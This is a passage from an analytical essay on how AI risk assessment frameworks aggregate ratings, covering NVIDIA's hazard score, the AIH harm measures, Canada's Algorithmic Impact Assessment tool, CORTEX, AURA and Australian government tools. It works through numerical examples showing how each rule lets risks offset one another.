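Cox also criticised risk matrices for their ambiguous inputs and outputs, because choosing a level takes subjective judgement and two assessors can rate the same risk differently. There is some evidence of such disagreement about AI harms. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, often gave the same incident different severity ratings because their information was incomplete. It also cites a study in which annotators disagreed on whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive.

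Asking experts for probabilities instead of levels doesn't necessarily help. They often interpret the same question differently, even when it concerns one narrow step, according to a reply in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about numerical models of AI risk. Those models also treat all their parameters as independent, a limitation acknowledged in the reply, since attackers may try more often once they realise that an attack is worthwhile. Correlation between likelihood and impact is therefore a problem for numerical models as well as matrices.

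In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) also blame optimism and company incentives, because a high rating can delay a launch. They want assessors to start from facts that others can check. An assessor begins at level 1 and may add a level for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, the severity of a data leak is at least 1 + 3 = 4. This makes a rating easier to audit, but it gives each factor equal weight, so a large number of users counts as much as very sensitive data. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the result, which brings back some of the judgement the list of factors was meant to replace.

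Their suggested formula also includes the effectiveness of controls, on a scale from 1 to 5:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

A risk with the highest likelihood and impact ratings has a score of 25 × 0.2 = 5 if its controls are rated 4. A risk with likelihood 2, impact 3 and the weakest controls has almost the same score, 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the controls are rated 5, the score is zero however likely and severe the harm is. An optimistic rating of the controls can therefore cancel out careful ratings of likelihood and impact. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that organisations still have to test the method in practice.

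### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers' safety frameworks often contain commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes AI models, is more specific about how it scores a hazard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, notes that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. NVIDIA's own document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), states that the company was not developing frontier models at the time but could apply the method to them.

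The formula extends the usual product of likelihood and severity with a third factor, observability:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four qualities each get 0.5, 1 or 2:

| Quality | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
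| Detectability | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Latent |
| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Within each pair of brackets, one quality offsets the other point for point. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 for severity, and a brief harm that strikes instantly gets 0.5 + 2, so the two count as equally severe. Between the three factors, the exchange is proportional, and doubling one makes up for halving another. Three very different hazards can therefore get the same score:

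| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, permanent, instantaneous, latent and random | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Very likely, permanent, instantaneous, easy to detect and localised | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Very likely, transient, gradual, latent and random | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Easy detection can offset permanence in the formula, although noticing a permanent harm after it has happened does not undo it. The more serious weakness is that severity consists only of duration and speed, which leaves out how badly a hazard hurts each person and how many people it hurts. A death and the loss of a family photograph could get the same severity score, because both are permanent and both can be instantaneous. This is a strange way to compare hazards as different as weapons of mass destruction and large-scale discrimination, which are both on the same document's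 list of systemic risks.

NVIDIA intends the score to help engineers make trade-offs when they choose safeguards, by letting them compare risks to safety with risks to other principles. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of an individual score gives little insight, and that the relative levels across models and types of risk are more useful. But a common scale supports such comparisons only if equal scores stand for risks that people would consider about equally bad, and the three hazards above give reason to doubt that they do.

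In the document's template for safeguards, an example disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of use and add a hidden watermark to the output. The published levels can't produce a 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. One way to get from 48 to 5 is to go from 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1). That would require the safeguards to cut the probability from high to very low and slow the onset from instantaneous to gradual, while the harm itself stayed permanent. The template records which quality each safeguard improves, which makes such claims easier to challenge than a single deduction from the total, but it gives no evidence for the size of the improvements in the example.

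Who must approve a product depends on a category from 1 to 5, which is separate from the hazard score and based on the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Ordinary safeguards don't lower this category, so a company could give a model a low hazard score after mitigation and still have to send it to an independent committee.

### Ranking harms by concentration

Some researchers have tried to rank AI harms from records of past incidents without assigning numerical values to severity levels. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies. The annotations sort harms into nine categories, such as physical or financial, and identify the group harmed. Vei and colleagues define severity by ranking nine groups of victims, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. They call this ranking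 illustrative and let users choose their own.

Their measure, AIH, takes the share of annotations in a category that concerns each group, plots the cumulative shares against the groups' ranks and calculates the area under the curve. With M groups, the formula simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / M

Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, because they mostly affect the groups at the top of the ranking. Physical and psychological harms follow at 0.73, and financial and business harms are lowest at 0.51. The simplified formula averages ranks, which treats each step between neighbouring groups as equal, although Vei and colleagues present the measure as free of assumptions about the distance between severity levels. The AIH is 0.5 if half of a category's harms fall on artists (rank 1) and half on the general public (rank 9), and also if they all fall on workers (rank 5). The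 measure is a compensatory rule, in which harm to a low-ranked group offsets harm to a high-ranked one.

The number of incidents has no effect either, because the formula uses shares, so a category with ten incidents can outrank one with a thousand. Vei and colleagues tested how much the ranking of victims matters. When they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the order of the harm categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. When they allowed any ranking, the AIH for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The results are therefore stable if people roughly agree on whose suffering is worst, but this is the question they are most likely to disagree on.

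*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies the approach to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has a severity rating from 0 to 5 for each of ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Here AIH uses the severity of the harm itself. For direct harm, malicious content ranks highest and environmental damage lowest. AIH still depends on an average, so if all other incidents have a rating of 1, one incident with a rating of 5 raises the result as much as four with a rating of 2.

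Giudici and colleagues combined the three kinds of rating using a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve, a tool for studying inequality, to several quantities at once. A Lorenz curve shows what share of all income the poorest tenth of a population receives, the poorest fifth, and so on, and the Gini index condenses the curve into one number that rises with inequality. To build a zonoid, the researchers take every possible subset of the observations, plot its share of the observations together with its share of each quantity, and form the smallest solid that contains all the points. In this study the observations are the five severity levels from 1 to 5, and the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The zonoid's indices are high when most incidents fall at the same severity level.

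They turn the earlier ranking upside down, as four of the ten types show:

| Type of harm | AIH for direct harm | Relative distance-Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

A second index in the study, based on the volume of the solid, ranks all ten types in the reverse order of their AIH for direct harm. This is because the incidents are highly concentrated at the harmless end. The formula gives an AIH of 0.25 when every incident has a rating of 1, so nearly all the incidents have the lowest positive rating for environmental damage. The distance-Gini index would be about 0.462 whether every incident had a 1 or a 5 on all three pathways.

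Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity, more incidents or more people affected. But they suggest that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms may deserve closer examination because they have the highest values. For most of these types, the data suggest the opposite. A regulator looking for the most severe harms would learn more from AIH or from a count of incidents rated 4 or 5. Neither method uses the tracker's fields for the number of people involved.

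## Adding and averaging scores

The simplest way to combine the ratings for each dimension into a single figure is to add or average them. Both rules take account of every dimension. If the welfare agency lowers its software's privacy risk by one point, the total falls, whereas under the maximum rule an improvement on any dimension but the worst changes nothing. Several middling problems also add up to a high total, which seems right for an agency that has to deal with all of them at once. But a low risk on one dimension can offset a high risk on another, at a rate equal to the ratio of their weights.

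Designs A and B show what such a rate commits an agency to. Design A looks safer with equal weights, but the two designs tie when fairness has a third of the weight and the other four dimensions have a sixth each. At those weights, one point of fairness is worth two points of privacy. An official who weights the other four equally and chooses Design A is therefore valuing a point of fairness at less than two points of privacy. People can argue about that comparison more easily than about a weight of 0.33.

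Sums and averages rank designs in the same order if assessors rate them all on the same dimensions, but adding a dimension can raise the sum while lowering the average. Suppose the agency adds a sixth dimension, environmental damage, and gives Design A a 1. Its sum rises from 13 to 14, while its average falls from 2.6 to about 2.3. If the agency approves any design with an average below 2.5, Design A now passes, even though it is as unfair as before.

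### How Canada's tool calculates a level

Canada's federal government uses a sum on real systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments must complete for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and it works in four steps:

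1. The tool adds the points for the answers to the risk questions. This raw impact score can reach 169.
2. It adds the points for safeguards and consultations. This mitigation score can reach 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: Level I up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

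A project with a raw score of 90 is at 53 percent, which is Level III. Enough mitigation points lower its score to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is Level II.

The level determines how much scrutiny a system gets, not whether a department may use it. According to a guide from the Government of Canada (2025), only projects at Level II or above must undergo peer review.

The published bands are slightly ambiguous because they run from 0 to 25 percent and then from 26 to 50, which leaves a gap between 25 and 26. A user on GitHub, where the tool's code is hosted, reported that people found the percentages confusing. The user converted them into points based on the maximum score at the time, 126, and put scores of 0 to 31 in Level I and 32 to 63 in Level II. With a maximum of 169, the same conversion makes 42, 84 and 126 the highest scores in Levels I, II and III.

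The point values are public. According to the Government of Canada's notes for developers, the stored name of each answer ends in its points, so an answer named "item1-3" is worth three. Anyone can therefore compare how much each answer is worth, which most frameworks don't make possible.

### What offsets what in the Canadian total

The Treasury Board Secretariat does not publish weights for fairness, privacy and so on. The weights follow from how many questions each area has and how many points each answer carries. An earlier, undated version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions, and a comparison of the two versions shows how the balance between areas has moved:

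| Risk area | Earlier maximum | Share of total | Maximum in May 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 126 | 100% | 169 | 100% |

The impact area covers what most people would call the harm: effects on rights, equality, health and income, how long they last and whether they are reversible. It is worth slightly fewer points than the data area. A project with full marks on impact and nothing elsewhere scores 52 out of 169, or 31 percent. That puts it at Level II, which the tool calls "moderate impact". Full marks on the algorithm and decision areas as well would raise the score to 75, or 44 percent, which is still Level II.

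Such a project is unlikely, because a system with serious effects on people will normally use personal data and score points for that. But the tool still relies heavily on risks occurring together. A project with the maximum impact score needs 33 more points to reach Level III and 75 more to reach Level IV. Those points are hard to score if its data come from a single source and it has no links to other systems.

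A real assessment shows the same balance. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old recalculations of unemployment benefits into those likely to raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and assign the rest to its officers. The raw score was 30, apparently out of a possible 126. The data answers contributed 18 of those points and the impact answers 9.

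Using several data sources added four points to the project's score, and so did connecting to other IT systems. Raising an answer about health from "little to no impact" to "moderate impact" adds only one point, so connecting to other IT systems counts as much as raising four such answers by one level. The department also rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the worst case it identified was that the model marks a claimant's file as "no change" when the claimant is due a higher benefit. It put the model's accuracy in identifying "no change" claims at 90 percent.

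One debatable answer can matter more than the choice of weights. The benefits project scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, two points below Level II. One question is whether the clients are "particularly vulnerable", and the department answered no for people claiming unemployment benefits. PSPC, the federal department that handles public servants' pay, answered yes to the same question in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases. A yes adds three points, so the same answer would have put the benefits project at Level II with 33 points, and it would have needed a peer review, a plain-language notice to the public and an analysis of its effects by gender and other characteristics.

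In the pay assistant's assessment, PSPC also reported a "moderate impact" on health and well-being, worth two points, and explained that the software would relieve staff of dull work and reduce their stress. The question covered the size of the impact but not whether it would be good or bad, so a benefit raised the risk score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) partly addresses this with an instruction for departments to describe potential risks and mitigations when they explain their rating.

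In a separate question on trade-offs, departments describe any conflicts they considered between the interests of clients and the aims of the programme. The answer is free text and carries no points. Employment and Social Development Canada reported no conflicts. PSPC listed speed, accuracy and quality, and said it would optimise all three.

A rough total is arguably good enough for most projects, because the tool allocates oversight and doesn't choose between designs. This argument is weaker at Level II, where the requirements printed with PSPC's assessment allow decisions without direct human involvement. A low score for simple data handling could keep a system with very serious effects at Level II, and so help to remove a human from its decisions.

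### The 15 percent deduction

Unlike the rest of the tool, the deduction for safeguards is all or nothing. The threshold is 80 percent of the 77 available mitigation points, or 61.6, so a project with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets all of it. Further points have no effect. For a project with a raw score of 130, the sixty-second point lowers the risk score by 19.5 points, from 77 percent to 65 percent, and moves the project from Level IV to Level III.

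The deduction lowers a project's level only near the boundaries, for raw scores of 43 to 49, 85 to 99 and 127 to 148. It is largest in the top range because it is a percentage of the raw score. A project could in principle score 130 and also have a good mitigation score, since the two scores come from separate sections of the questionnaire. But even with the maximum points for both impact and data, it would need 23 points from the other areas. The three published assessments discussed here have much lower raw scores, between 30 and 54 out of 126.

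They do show the cliff, though. The earlier version had a maximum of 46 mitigation points, so departments needed 37 for the deduction. An immigration system assessed by IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, had a raw score of 52 and 35 mitigation points, so its final score stayed at 52. In the first version of PSPC's assessment, the pay assistant had a raw score of 54 and 37 mitigation points, so its final score was 46. The project with the higher raw score ended up six points lower because it had two more mitigation points. Both projects were at Level II with or without the deduction, so in this case the difference did not affect their duties.

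The deduction also doesn't depend on which safeguards the points come from. Consultations are worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consults nobody can still reach 67 and get the full deduction. Points for privacy measures and audit trails can likewise reduce a score that comes mostly from effects on vulnerable people.

Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many safeguards are only plans. The pay assistant was at that stage when it received its deduction. In the 2025 text, several questions have two versions, one about what departments will do, for the design phase, and one about what they have done, for the implementation phase. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into production, which should reveal any promised safeguards that are missing, if someone checks.

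The 2025 revision seems to have slightly reduced the effect of the 80 percent threshold by moving some safeguards. In the earlier questionnaire, a department earned mitigation points for naming who was accountable for the system and for controlling who could access it, but those points had no effect unless the total reached 80 percent. Both questions are now in the section on the system, which counts toward the raw impact score. If a missing safeguard adds points there, as one would expect, each of these safeguards now affects the score on its own.

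### Unknown answers and revised weights

The instructions tell departments to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but incautious for questions about risk. A department that doesn't know whether its system affects a vulnerable group gets the same score as one that has checked and found that it doesn't. If ten unknown answers should have scored three points each, the total would be 30 points too low. That is 18 percent of the maximum, and a level spans only 25 percent.

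The 2025 text adds an "unsure" option to two important questions, on whether the training data represent the clients and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. Departments that choose it must explain why they are unsure, so readers of the published assessment can at least see what the department doesn't know. A better general rule would be to score unsure answers as the highest risk on risk questions and the least mitigation on mitigation questions, and to let departments lower their score by finding out the answer.

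Corriveau, then an adviser at the Treasury Board Secretariat, called scoring "our greatest challenge" in his 2018 proposal, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, and reported that his team had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. The plan at the time was to code every answer in five categories, including socioeconomic impact, data management and procedural fairness, so that departments could see exactly where their risk came from. The published results still list the points beside each answer, so a reader can find out that 18 of 30 points came from data, but the level depends only on the total.

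Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published in August 2024 by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, draws on interviews with two officials who oversee the tool. The team sets the points for a new question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. This is a reasonable way to compare two questions, but it doesn't control the balance between areas, which also depends on how many questions each area has. The algorithm area's share nearly doubled between the two versions in the table, while the project area's share fell from 21 to 13 percent. These changes may have been intended, or they could be a side effect of adding and moving questions.

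Revisions also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. A score of 30 points was 24 percent of the earlier maximum but is 18 percent of the current one. Because the tool divides by the maximum, each new question lowers the percentage score of any project that gets no points on it, just as adding a sixth dimension lowered Design A's average.

Kaye warns that such scores can create new risks through errors and misinterpretation. The officials told her that IT departments had often handled the early assessments, and that assessments had improved as departments brought in legal and subject experts. The score is a mechanical sum of answers that reflect a department's judgement of its own project, but outsiders can challenge that judgement because the answers are published. Kaye describes the immigration department's assessments as the main public source of information about the automated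 systems that affect immigrants and refugees.

### Averages inside averages

The VCIO (values, criteria, indicators, observables) model, which VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012, averages scores on several levels. A value such as transparency consists of criteria, each criterion has indicators, and assessors rate each indicator by what they can observe about the system.

Nested averages can produce weights that nobody chose, because dividing a criterion into more indicators reduces the weight of each one. Suppose a value has two criteria, one with two indicators and the other with five, and the assessor takes a plain average at each level. Each indicator under the first criterion then has a weight of one quarter, and each under the second has a weight of one tenth. One point on an indicator under the first criterion therefore offsets two and a half points on an indicator under the second, only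 because of how the indicators are grouped. If the assessor averaged all seven indicators directly, each would have a weight of one seventh.

The structure limits some trade-offs if the result shows each value separately. A good privacy grade can't hide a bad fairness grade when both appear on the label, but a good indicator can still hide a bad one within fairness. Averaging doesn't set a minimum for any value or indicator, so a buyer who considers some failing unacceptable has to set one separately.

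Benchmarks for language models raise the same issue. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve hazard categories and grades them in each category and overall. Any overall rate of unsafe responses is an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. If the twelve categories had equal numbers of prompts, a chatbot that gave unsafe responses to 12 percent of the prompts about one hazard and to none of the others would have an overall rate of 1 percent. A chatbot that gave unsafe responses to 1 percent of the prompts in every category would have the same overall rate. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to children has good reason to distinguish between the two, and it would need the category grades to do so.

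The number of prompts in a category is also a poor measure of how bad an unsafe response would be. A benchmark designer needs enough prompts to measure the rate of unsafe responses reliably, and that number can be the same for insults and for instructions on making weapons. If every unsafe response then counts equally in the overall rate, a model that produces one fewer insult and one more set of weapons instructions gets the same score.

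### Adjustable weights in CORTEX

In the Canadian tool a central team sets the points, while some newer proposals leave the weights to the user. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning or discriminatory outcomes, and proposed a formula for scoring each group in a given system. With their default weights it is

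Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U depends on the likelihood L and impact I of the vulnerability, each scored from 0 to 5. The other five terms describe the system: how sensitive its context is (C), how much regulation and governance it is subject to (G), its technical exposure (T), its exposure to the public (E) and the risk left over after safeguards (R). All six terms lie between 0 and 1. A score of 0.85 or more is critical, 0.70 to 0.84 is high, 0.50 to 0.69 is moderate, 0.30 to 0.49 is low, and anything lower is minimal.

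The five system terms together have 65 percent of the weight, and they are the same for all 29 vulnerabilities of a system. They therefore act as a fixed starting score. For a general-purpose chatbot the published values give 0.438, so a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, while the worst possible likelihood and impact bring it only to 0.770. With the suggested values for other systems, the ranges are as follows:

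| System | Score at zero likelihood | Score at maximum likelihood and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.358 (low) | 0.690 (moderate) |
| General-purpose chatbot | 0.438 (low) | 0.770 (high) |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.563 (moderate) | 0.895 (critical) |
| Facial recognition in public | 0.595 (moderate) | 0.928 (critical) |

No vulnerability of the chatbot can be critical, however likely and harmful it is, and none can be minimal, even if it never occurs. Multiplying the scores would handle the second case better, because a likelihood of zero would make the whole score zero whatever the context. Context rightly raises the score of a medical system, but it raises all the system's vulnerabilities by the same amount, so it can't make privacy more important than accuracy in a hospital and less important somewhere else.

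The term for likelihood (L) and impact (I) has a problem too. The formula is U = 1 − e^(−kLI), with k = 3 and the product of L and I rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Muhammad and colleagues want the most dangerous combinations to escalate disproportionately, but this curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Increasing L × I from 0 to 5, before rescaling, raises the overall score by 0.158, while increasing it from 20 to 25 raises the score by only 0.014.

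The governance term, G, also rises for two reasons that have opposite implications for risk. Systems under strict regulation get a high G because regulators consider them dangerous, which makes sense. But a company whose AI management is externally audited also gets a higher G than one that only documents its processes. With a weight of 0.15, an increase in G from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.015 to the risk score, so a company that improves its oversight looks slightly riskier. An organisation that adjusts the weights without noticing this could make the effect larger.

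Muhammad and colleagues suggest that users take weights from expert judgement, the priorities of their sector, sensitivity tests or entropy-based methods. Experts can judge which risks matter, while entropy-based methods derive weights from the data, giving more weight to factors whose values vary more between the systems being compared. This helps to tell the systems apart, but a factor on which they all do equally badly would get almost no weight.

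To deal with uncertainty, Muhammad and colleagues recalculated the scores many times with slightly different inputs. The results were stable, with standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015 for the ten vulnerabilities tested. But the researchers used the same weights in every run, so the results don't show how much the scores depend on the weights. If all six terms had equal weights, the chatbot's score for hallucination, meaning false statements by the model, would fall from 0.705 to about 0.686, moving it from the high tier to moderate. If U had a weight of 0.60 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the score for a vulnerability that never occurs would fall from 0.438 to 0.269, moving it from low to minimal. Both sets of weights seem as defensible as the defaults. The researchers leave alternative weights for healthcare and other sectors to future work, although a wrong tier would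 matter most in these uses.

### An average with a warning attached

*AURA*, a framework for assessing AI agents, keeps the weighted average but also reports how widely the scores spread around it. An assessor, who may be a language model, scores each dimension in each context from 0 to 1. The framework multiplies the weighted average of these scores by 100 to get a risk score called gamma. It measures spread with a concentration coefficient, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores. The coefficient is 0 if all the scores are equal and 100 if half of the weight is on scores of 0 and half on scores of 1.

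Applied to the two designs, with ratings from 1 to 5 converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and equal weights, the method gives:

| Design | Scores | Gamma | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 on four dimensions, 1 on fairness | 40 | 60 |
| B | 0.5 on all five | 50 | 0 |

Design A still has the lower average, but the second number shows that one or more scores lie far from it. The framework recommends reviewing the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high. An agency that does this would find the unfair flagging at once, without first having to agree on a weight for fairness. Reporting the spread as well is an easy improvement on a bare average, and any scheme that reports an average has little reason not to do it.

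*AURA*'s sample thresholds use only gamma, so the concentration coefficient's warning does not affect the decision. The agent may proceed automatically if gamma is below 30, needs some mitigation between 30 and 60, and must refer the action to a human above 60. The framework also suggests giving 50 percent of the weight to universal dimensions, 40 percent to those of the field and 10 percent to dangers specific to the action. Suppose an agent is about to delete a company's only copy of a database. The dimensions specific to this action score 1, and everything else scores 0.1 because the deletion involves no personal data, discrimination or legal problem. Gamma is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, so the agent may proceed even though the concentration coefficient is 54.

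Users can prevent this with other parts of the framework. A high spread can trigger a question to a human, and rules can require escalation whenever a particular dimension is high. In *AURA*'s example, an agent wants to fill in a sign-up form on a website it has no reason to trust. The action scores 0.80 for consent and 0.72 for autonomy. Its gamma is 58, just below the level for referral to a human, so the agent only has to confirm the user's email address and identity before it submits the form. A rule that referred any action with a consent score above 0.75 would have sent this one to a human.

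Weights in *AURA* can change from one action to the next because a language model may propose the dimensions while the agent is running. If each dimension has equal weight and the model lists data leaks, surveillance and consent separately instead of under privacy, privacy counts three times. *AURA* keeps a record of scores that people can inspect and edit, so an operator could find out afterwards that this happened. The operator would have to check the record, because the gamma score would be on the same scale from 0 to 100 whether privacy was counted once or three times.

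## Letting the worst dimension decide

Under the maximum rule, the overall rating equals the worst rating on any dimension:

R = max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅)

This gives Design A a 5 and Design B a 3, so the welfare agency prefers Design B, although Design A has the better equal-weight average. Design A's ratings of 2 on the other four dimensions do not affect its overall rating, and it would beat Design B only if the engineers cut its fairness risk from 5 to 2.

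The rule uses only the order of the levels, so it is safe for ordinal scales. If the agency renumbers the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, Design A scores 16 and Design B scores 4, so the rule still favours Design B. The averages become 4.8 and 4.0, which switches the average's preference to Design B even though nobody's assessment of either design has changed. However, the dimensions must share one scale, so whoever defines the levels has to compare unlike harms even without setting weights.

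### The Australian government's tool

Australia's federal government applies the rule to its own AI systems in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (December 2025). Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the uses that the government's AI policy covers. These include any use that will materially influence administrative decisions affecting people, so software that selects benefit claims for checks would almost certainly qualify.

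The first part of the tool works in four steps:

1. For each of eight risk categories, an assessing officer chooses a likelihood level and one of five consequence levels, from insignificant to severe.
2. The officer reads a rating of low, medium or high from a risk matrix and explains it.
3. If the rating is uncertain or people disagree about it, the officer chooses the higher one.
4. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall inherent risk rating.

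The eight categories are access to government services; unfair discrimination; stereotyping; harm to people, organisations or the environment; privacy; security problems due to sensitive data; security problems due to the system itself; and damage to public confidence in the government. Two concern security, so a sum with equal weights would count security twice. Under the maximum rule the overlap doesn't matter, because two high ratings have the same effect as one.

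The overall rating determines what the agency must do next. The duties in this table come from the guidance and from the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, which is part of the policy.

| Overall inherent rating | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Low | The assessing officer may recommend stopping here, and an approving officer decides |
| Medium | The agency completes a full assessment, changes the use until every risk is low, or drops it. It should also consider oversight by a board or senior executive |
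| High | The agency has the same three options. If it goes ahead, a board or senior executive must oversee the use, the agency must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency, and a review must follow at least every 12 months |

Suppose Design A's unfair flagging would do major, tangible harm to several communities. The guidance classes this as a "major" consequence, and suppose its likelihood is "possible". The matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, from an earlier federal policy, rates this combination high. If the current matrix does the same, Design A is a high-risk use even with low ratings in the other seven categories.

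The earlier matrix also gives a medium rating to a severe harm with the lowest likelihood, so a possible catastrophe would always trigger at least the choice between a full assessment and a change of plan. This is stricter than the colouring that follows from Cox's conditions, where everything at the lowest likelihood is green. But a low likelihood still lowers the rating of a severe harm from high to medium before the maximum rule applies, and the rule prevents offsetting only between categories.

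The guidance bases the overall rating on inherent risk, with only existing baseline controls in place. This is a change from the draft that 21 agencies piloted in 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, assessors in the pilot considered safeguards when choosing their ratings, including some that were only planned. Under a maximum rule, one optimistic claim about a safeguard can lower the whole result if it concerns the worst category. Under the draft, the welfare agency could have promised to have a second official recheck flagged claims, rated discrimination as low on that basis, and skipped the full assessment. Under the current tool, it has to change the system's scope or function to get a lower rating.

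The maximum rule does not apply to the overall residual rating. After the full assessment, officers list the medium and high risks with their safeguards and "choose" this rating, but the guidance gives no rule for choosing it. One officer might take the highest remaining risk and another might make a rough average, and the rating would not show which method they used. A lenient residual rating doesn't remove the extra duties for high-risk uses, though, because those duties depend on the inherent rating.

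Agencies may use their own process instead of the tool if it produces the same or a higher risk outcome. This rules out a plain average, which can never be above the highest rating and is usually below it.

The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies treat a product with many uses, such as Microsoft Copilot, as a single use at its highest level of risk, or assess each use separately. If staff use an assistant to tidy up meeting notes and to summarise medical evidence for benefit decisions, the first option subjects both tasks to the requirements for the riskier one. Separate assessments avoid this without lowering the rating of the riskier use.

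### Counting risks as well

Under the framework issued by the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW Government, 2022), assessors recorded both the highest risk and the number of risks rated medium or above for each of five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Every risk rated medium or above needed effective mitigations.

The number of risks had little effect on the decision. For "operational" systems, which act or make recommendations in near real time, the required steps depended on whether there was any high or very high risk, any medium risk, or neither. A project with one high risk needed the same legal advice, pilot and formal review as a project with twenty. Under the overall assessment, projects that only analysed historical data could go ahead at any risk rating, though the team had to review its safeguards if the results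 could inform important decisions. The maximum rule therefore applied in full only to some systems.

The rating that triggered outside review also changed. In the 2022 version, it was a residual risk of mid-range or higher, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's guide, *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*. In a later version, OpenGov Asia reported, agencies had to go to the AI Review Committee only if the residual risk was still high or greater. A project whose worst residual risk was mid-range would have gone to outside reviewers only under the earlier threshold. The maximum rule identifies the worst rating, but someone else has to decide how bad that rating must be to trigger action.

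The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) drew on the New South Wales framework for its own draft. The ACT Government's *About the AI Assurance Framework* combines the highest risk with the number of risks ranked medium or higher for each of eight principles. Projects rated low can proceed, and those rated medium or high go to an advisory group. Under the accompanying draft policy (ACT Government, 2024), the group offers guidance on medium risks and advises teams to reconsider or pause high-risk projects.

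The draft doesn't explain how to combine the highest rating and the count into one rating. If a 3 is medium, Design A has a highest rating of 5 and a count of 1, while Design B has a highest rating of 3 and a count of 5. Each design is better on one figure, so the agency again has two numbers and no rule for combining them. It could compare the highest ratings first and use the count only to break ties.

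The draft treats unknown answers more cautiously than the Canadian tool, which gives them the lowest score. If a project goes ahead with unanswered questions, the team must treat them as midrange risks. Under a maximum rule, one unanswered question can then raise an otherwise low-risk project to medium. But if the project already has a high rating elsewhere, even ten unanswered questions don't change the maximum and appear only in the count.

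### A redesign that mixes rules

New South Wales has since replaced its framework, and GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* covered the launch in February 2026. An official interviewed in the NSW Government's *AI for public servants* said the old assessment took more than 40 hours and left agencies to rate their own risk. The new one starts with 16 questions about the system, and built-in logic calculates the risk rating before any mitigations.

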